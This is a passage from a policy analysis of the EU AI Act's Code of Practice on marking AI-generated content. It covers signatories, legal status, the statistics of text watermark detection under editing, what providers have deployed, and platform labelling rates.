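- **Preservation.** They must try to keep existing metadata when somebody feeds marked content into their system, and their terms of use must prohibit tampering with it.

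Industry disliked much of this. At a roundtable that the law firm Clifford Chance convened in the spring of 2026 with Amazon's support, participants argued that text is too easy to edit for watermarks to work well (Clifford Chance, 2026). They also said that some watermarking systems increase the bandwidth demand of video by about 20%. The firm recommended exempting all plain text. The drafters kept the requirement but allowed companies to restrict the detectors.

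WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, thought the second draft was too weak. The first draft had required developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to build marks into the models themselves. The second draft dropped this requirement, and the final Code only encourages the practice. WITNESS warned that people running disinformation campaigns could use such models privately, with no one obliged to mark the output. Developers replied that users can weaken these marks by retraining the model. WITNESS accepted this but argued that an imperfect obstacle is better than none.

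WITNESS also asked signatories to publish summaries of their test results, but the final Code only requires them to give documentation to authorities on request. That is a serious omission, because companies are largely setting their own tests.

### The February 2027 date

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for querying each other's detectors, mark the content with a public signpost that identifies the right detector, or build a shared detector. They may also choose another solution that works comparably well.

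The date matches the Commission's original proposal for the end of the grace period, but there is no good evidence that the drafters copied it. The Code does not explain the date. Cooley's summary of the March draft describes a duty to cooperate on a common detection interface but mentions no deadline, so the drafters may have added the date later. By June, the legislators had already agreed to end the grace period in December. The simplest explanation is that the drafters, like the Commission, allowed six months from 2 August.

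The Code can't postpone the legal duty to make marks interoperable. But that duty depends on what is technically feasible, and the Code notes that interoperability standards existed only for signed metadata. The Commission's favourable assessment suggests it accepts the later date. A company outside the Code could make the same argument, but it would have to prove its case itself.

### Who signed

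By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two sections, according to the European Commission's list. The section on marking had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the 103 may not run generators, because suppliers of models and marking tools can also sign.

Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Their absence doesn't prove they refused, since companies can sign at any time and none of the five appears to have publicly rejected the Code. Of the companies at Amazon's roundtable, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia later signed, while Colossyan and Photoroom are not listed.

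Meta signed the code with some reservations. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. Companies can't pick individual commitments, however, so they have to accept the whole section on marking or stay out of it.

### What a signature is worth

Following the Code does not guarantee compliance, although the European Commission calls it a "legally certain pathway to guarantee and demonstrate compliance". The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Delbianco and colleagues explain that it also does not create a presumption of conformity. A company that follows an official harmonised standard gets that presumption, so an authority has to treat its product as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary.

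Signing the Code still brings a considerable practical advantage. The Commission has said enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to document how their own methods satisfy Article 50, and may have to compare those methods with the Code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

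This makes the Code less voluntary than it looks, especially for a small company without a legal department. But providers can still use their own watermark if it's better, and even signatories may replace the two marks with another technique if they can prove it works at least as well.

The Digital Omnibus on AI also changed the legal basis for the Code. The original Article 50(7) let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that applies a law in detail), which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The amended version drops that option. The Commission now consults the AI Board and then assesses whether following a code is adequate to ensure compliance. The amendment took effect on 27 July, which explains why the Commission and the Board still issued separate assessments earlier that month.

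The Commission still has the power to impose common rules if it considers a code inadequate. It can't easily do so now because it has just found this Code adequate. It could reverse that finding if the marks perform badly, and the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years.

### How much text does a watermark need?

A provider can add a text watermark by a given date and still find that it is hard to detect. The best-known method is SynthID-Text, which Google developed and Anthropic has adapted for its Claude models. It works while the model is choosing its words:

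1. The model calculates which tokens could plausibly come next.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding few tokens (usually four), gives each candidate a score that looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The model draws several candidates and holds a tournament in which higher scores win.
4. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

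Each score therefore depends on five tokens: the chosen one and the four before it. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, the chance that all five remain intact is 0.9⁵, or 59%. (Replacing 10% of the words is not quite the same, because one word can contain several tokens.)

The detector can't distinguish which scores are intact, so it averages all of them and finds a signal 59% as strong. Random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the length, so the detector needs 1/0.59², or about 2.9, times as much text to reach the same certainty. If someone replaces 20% of the tokens, it needs about 9.3 times as much.

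Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for the number of tokens required. For a detector that catches 95% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, it becomes approximately:

n = 15.8 / (4ε²(1 − δ)¹⁰)

Here δ is the share of tokens replaced and ε is the strength of the original signal. In the more varied of the two kinds of simulated text, ε was 0.095, which gives about 440 tokens for unedited text and 1,250 after 10% replacement. In the more predictable kind, where the model had less choice between words, ε was 0.047 and the figures rise to about 1,800 and 5,100. The Code requires a watermark on text of 200 tokens or more.

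They checked the theory on a small artificial text generator with a simplified, single-round version of the tournament. The program produced marked and unmarked documents from the same word probabilities, then replaced tokens at random. The detector could report that the evidence supported a watermark, that it didn't, or that the result was inconclusive.

With 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked documents that were 200 tokens long, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. It confirmed the watermark in 90% of those that were 3,200 tokens long.

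The researchers also calibrated a detector on clean text so that it would miss no more than about 10% of marked documents. When 15% of the tokens were replaced, it wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to 99.8% of marked documents, depending on the type and length of text. This result matters more for compliance testing than the first because a provider that tests only fresh output could report excellent results for a detector that fails on text people have edited.

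The simulation left out paraphrasing and translation, and its artificial text lacks the structure of real language, so its exact percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude or Gemini. But the underlying problem also appears with real models.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark and set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked answers. The detector found 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, even though nobody had edited them.

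The watermark didn't measurably affect the quality of the prose beyond the ordinary variation between two runs. On 364 programming problems, the share of correct programs fell by three percentage points with one model and didn't measurably change with the other. Detection of code was barely better than chance, because there are few equally good choices for the next symbol in a program. The results for code may not matter legally, since the Commission's draft guidelines of May excluded source code from the marking duty, according to Clifford Chance.

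Nemecek and colleagues used a basic detector, and companies may have better ones. But the shortage of evidence in a short passage is a statistical problem that two more months of grace wouldn't have solved. The Code is right to let companies restrict access to text detectors, because a false result could harm a student or job applicant. The restriction also means most people who read marked text can't check it.

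### What providers had built

Anthropic is the clearest evidence that a large provider could add marks quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), it watermarks text from every Claude model launched on or after 2 August 2026 and attaches signed metadata to generated media files. The marks apply worldwide, and users can't switch off the text watermark.

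Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* says the company was still adding support for the marks to older models. Android Authority reported that it planned to do this during the grace period. By marking new models immediately, Anthropic avoided the unsettled question of whether adding a new model to an existing chat service ends that service's grace period.

Some users disliked the launch because they feared that the watermark would damage their code or identify them. Nemecek and colleagues report that some cancelled their subscriptions, and that a tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. Nobody had published evidence that the tool worked. Anthropic replied that the watermark carried no identifying information, but outsiders couldn't verify this because they had no access to the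 system that manages its keys. Anthropic had promised a public detection service but hadn't released it when Nemecek and colleagues wrote.

A watermark can also appear on text that a person mostly wrote, such as a press release that an employee drafted and then asked Claude to tidy up. The legal exemption for standard editing would probably cover some of these cases, but Anthropic marks all text from supported models anyway.

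Google had more of a head start, as it has watermarked text in its Gemini consumer products since 2024 and tested the method on nearly 20 million live responses. Yet according to a reply on its developer forum in autumn 2026, no public or self-service tool could check text from the Gemini service for developers. Google's detector portal covered only images, video and audio. The lack of a public text detector doesn't necessarily breach the Code, but verified experts must have some means of access.

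Watermarking is further along for images than for text. Google and OpenAI use SynthID watermarks on generated images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it, partly because it was easy to remove. By signing the Code, OpenAI has now committed to watermarking text as well.

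The 2 December deadline for adding marks was therefore realistic, at least for large companies. It was probably harder to meet for smaller companies whose model suppliers provided no marks. There is still no public count of how many existing systems had working marks on that date.

### Do platforms use the marks?

Poland's case against the grace period relied partly on platforms using the marks, but in practice they often don't. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for terms related to AI and to risks such as election manipulation. Experts classified 500 of the posts by hand, and only 33% of the deepfakes they identified carried a label from the platform.

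Some of those deepfakes may have had no hidden mark for platforms to find, so the researchers ran a second test. They uploaded content made with ten popular AI tools, all of it carrying standard signals of its origin. The platforms labelled 61% of these uploads. They also commonly stripped the signals afterwards, so anyone who downloaded the file would have lost that evidence.

An earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, found lower rates of about 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14% on Instagram. The tests used different tools and platforms, so they don't show how much labelling has improved.

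A watermark could survive when a platform strips the metadata, but the platform would need the right detector to read it. Nemecek and colleagues found that providers were using separate schemes and keys with no shared way to query them. The February 2027 commitment should help, but Article 50(2) doesn't require platforms to look for marks, and the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. The owners of Instagram and YouTube have signed the section on marking, but TikTok and X are not on the list.
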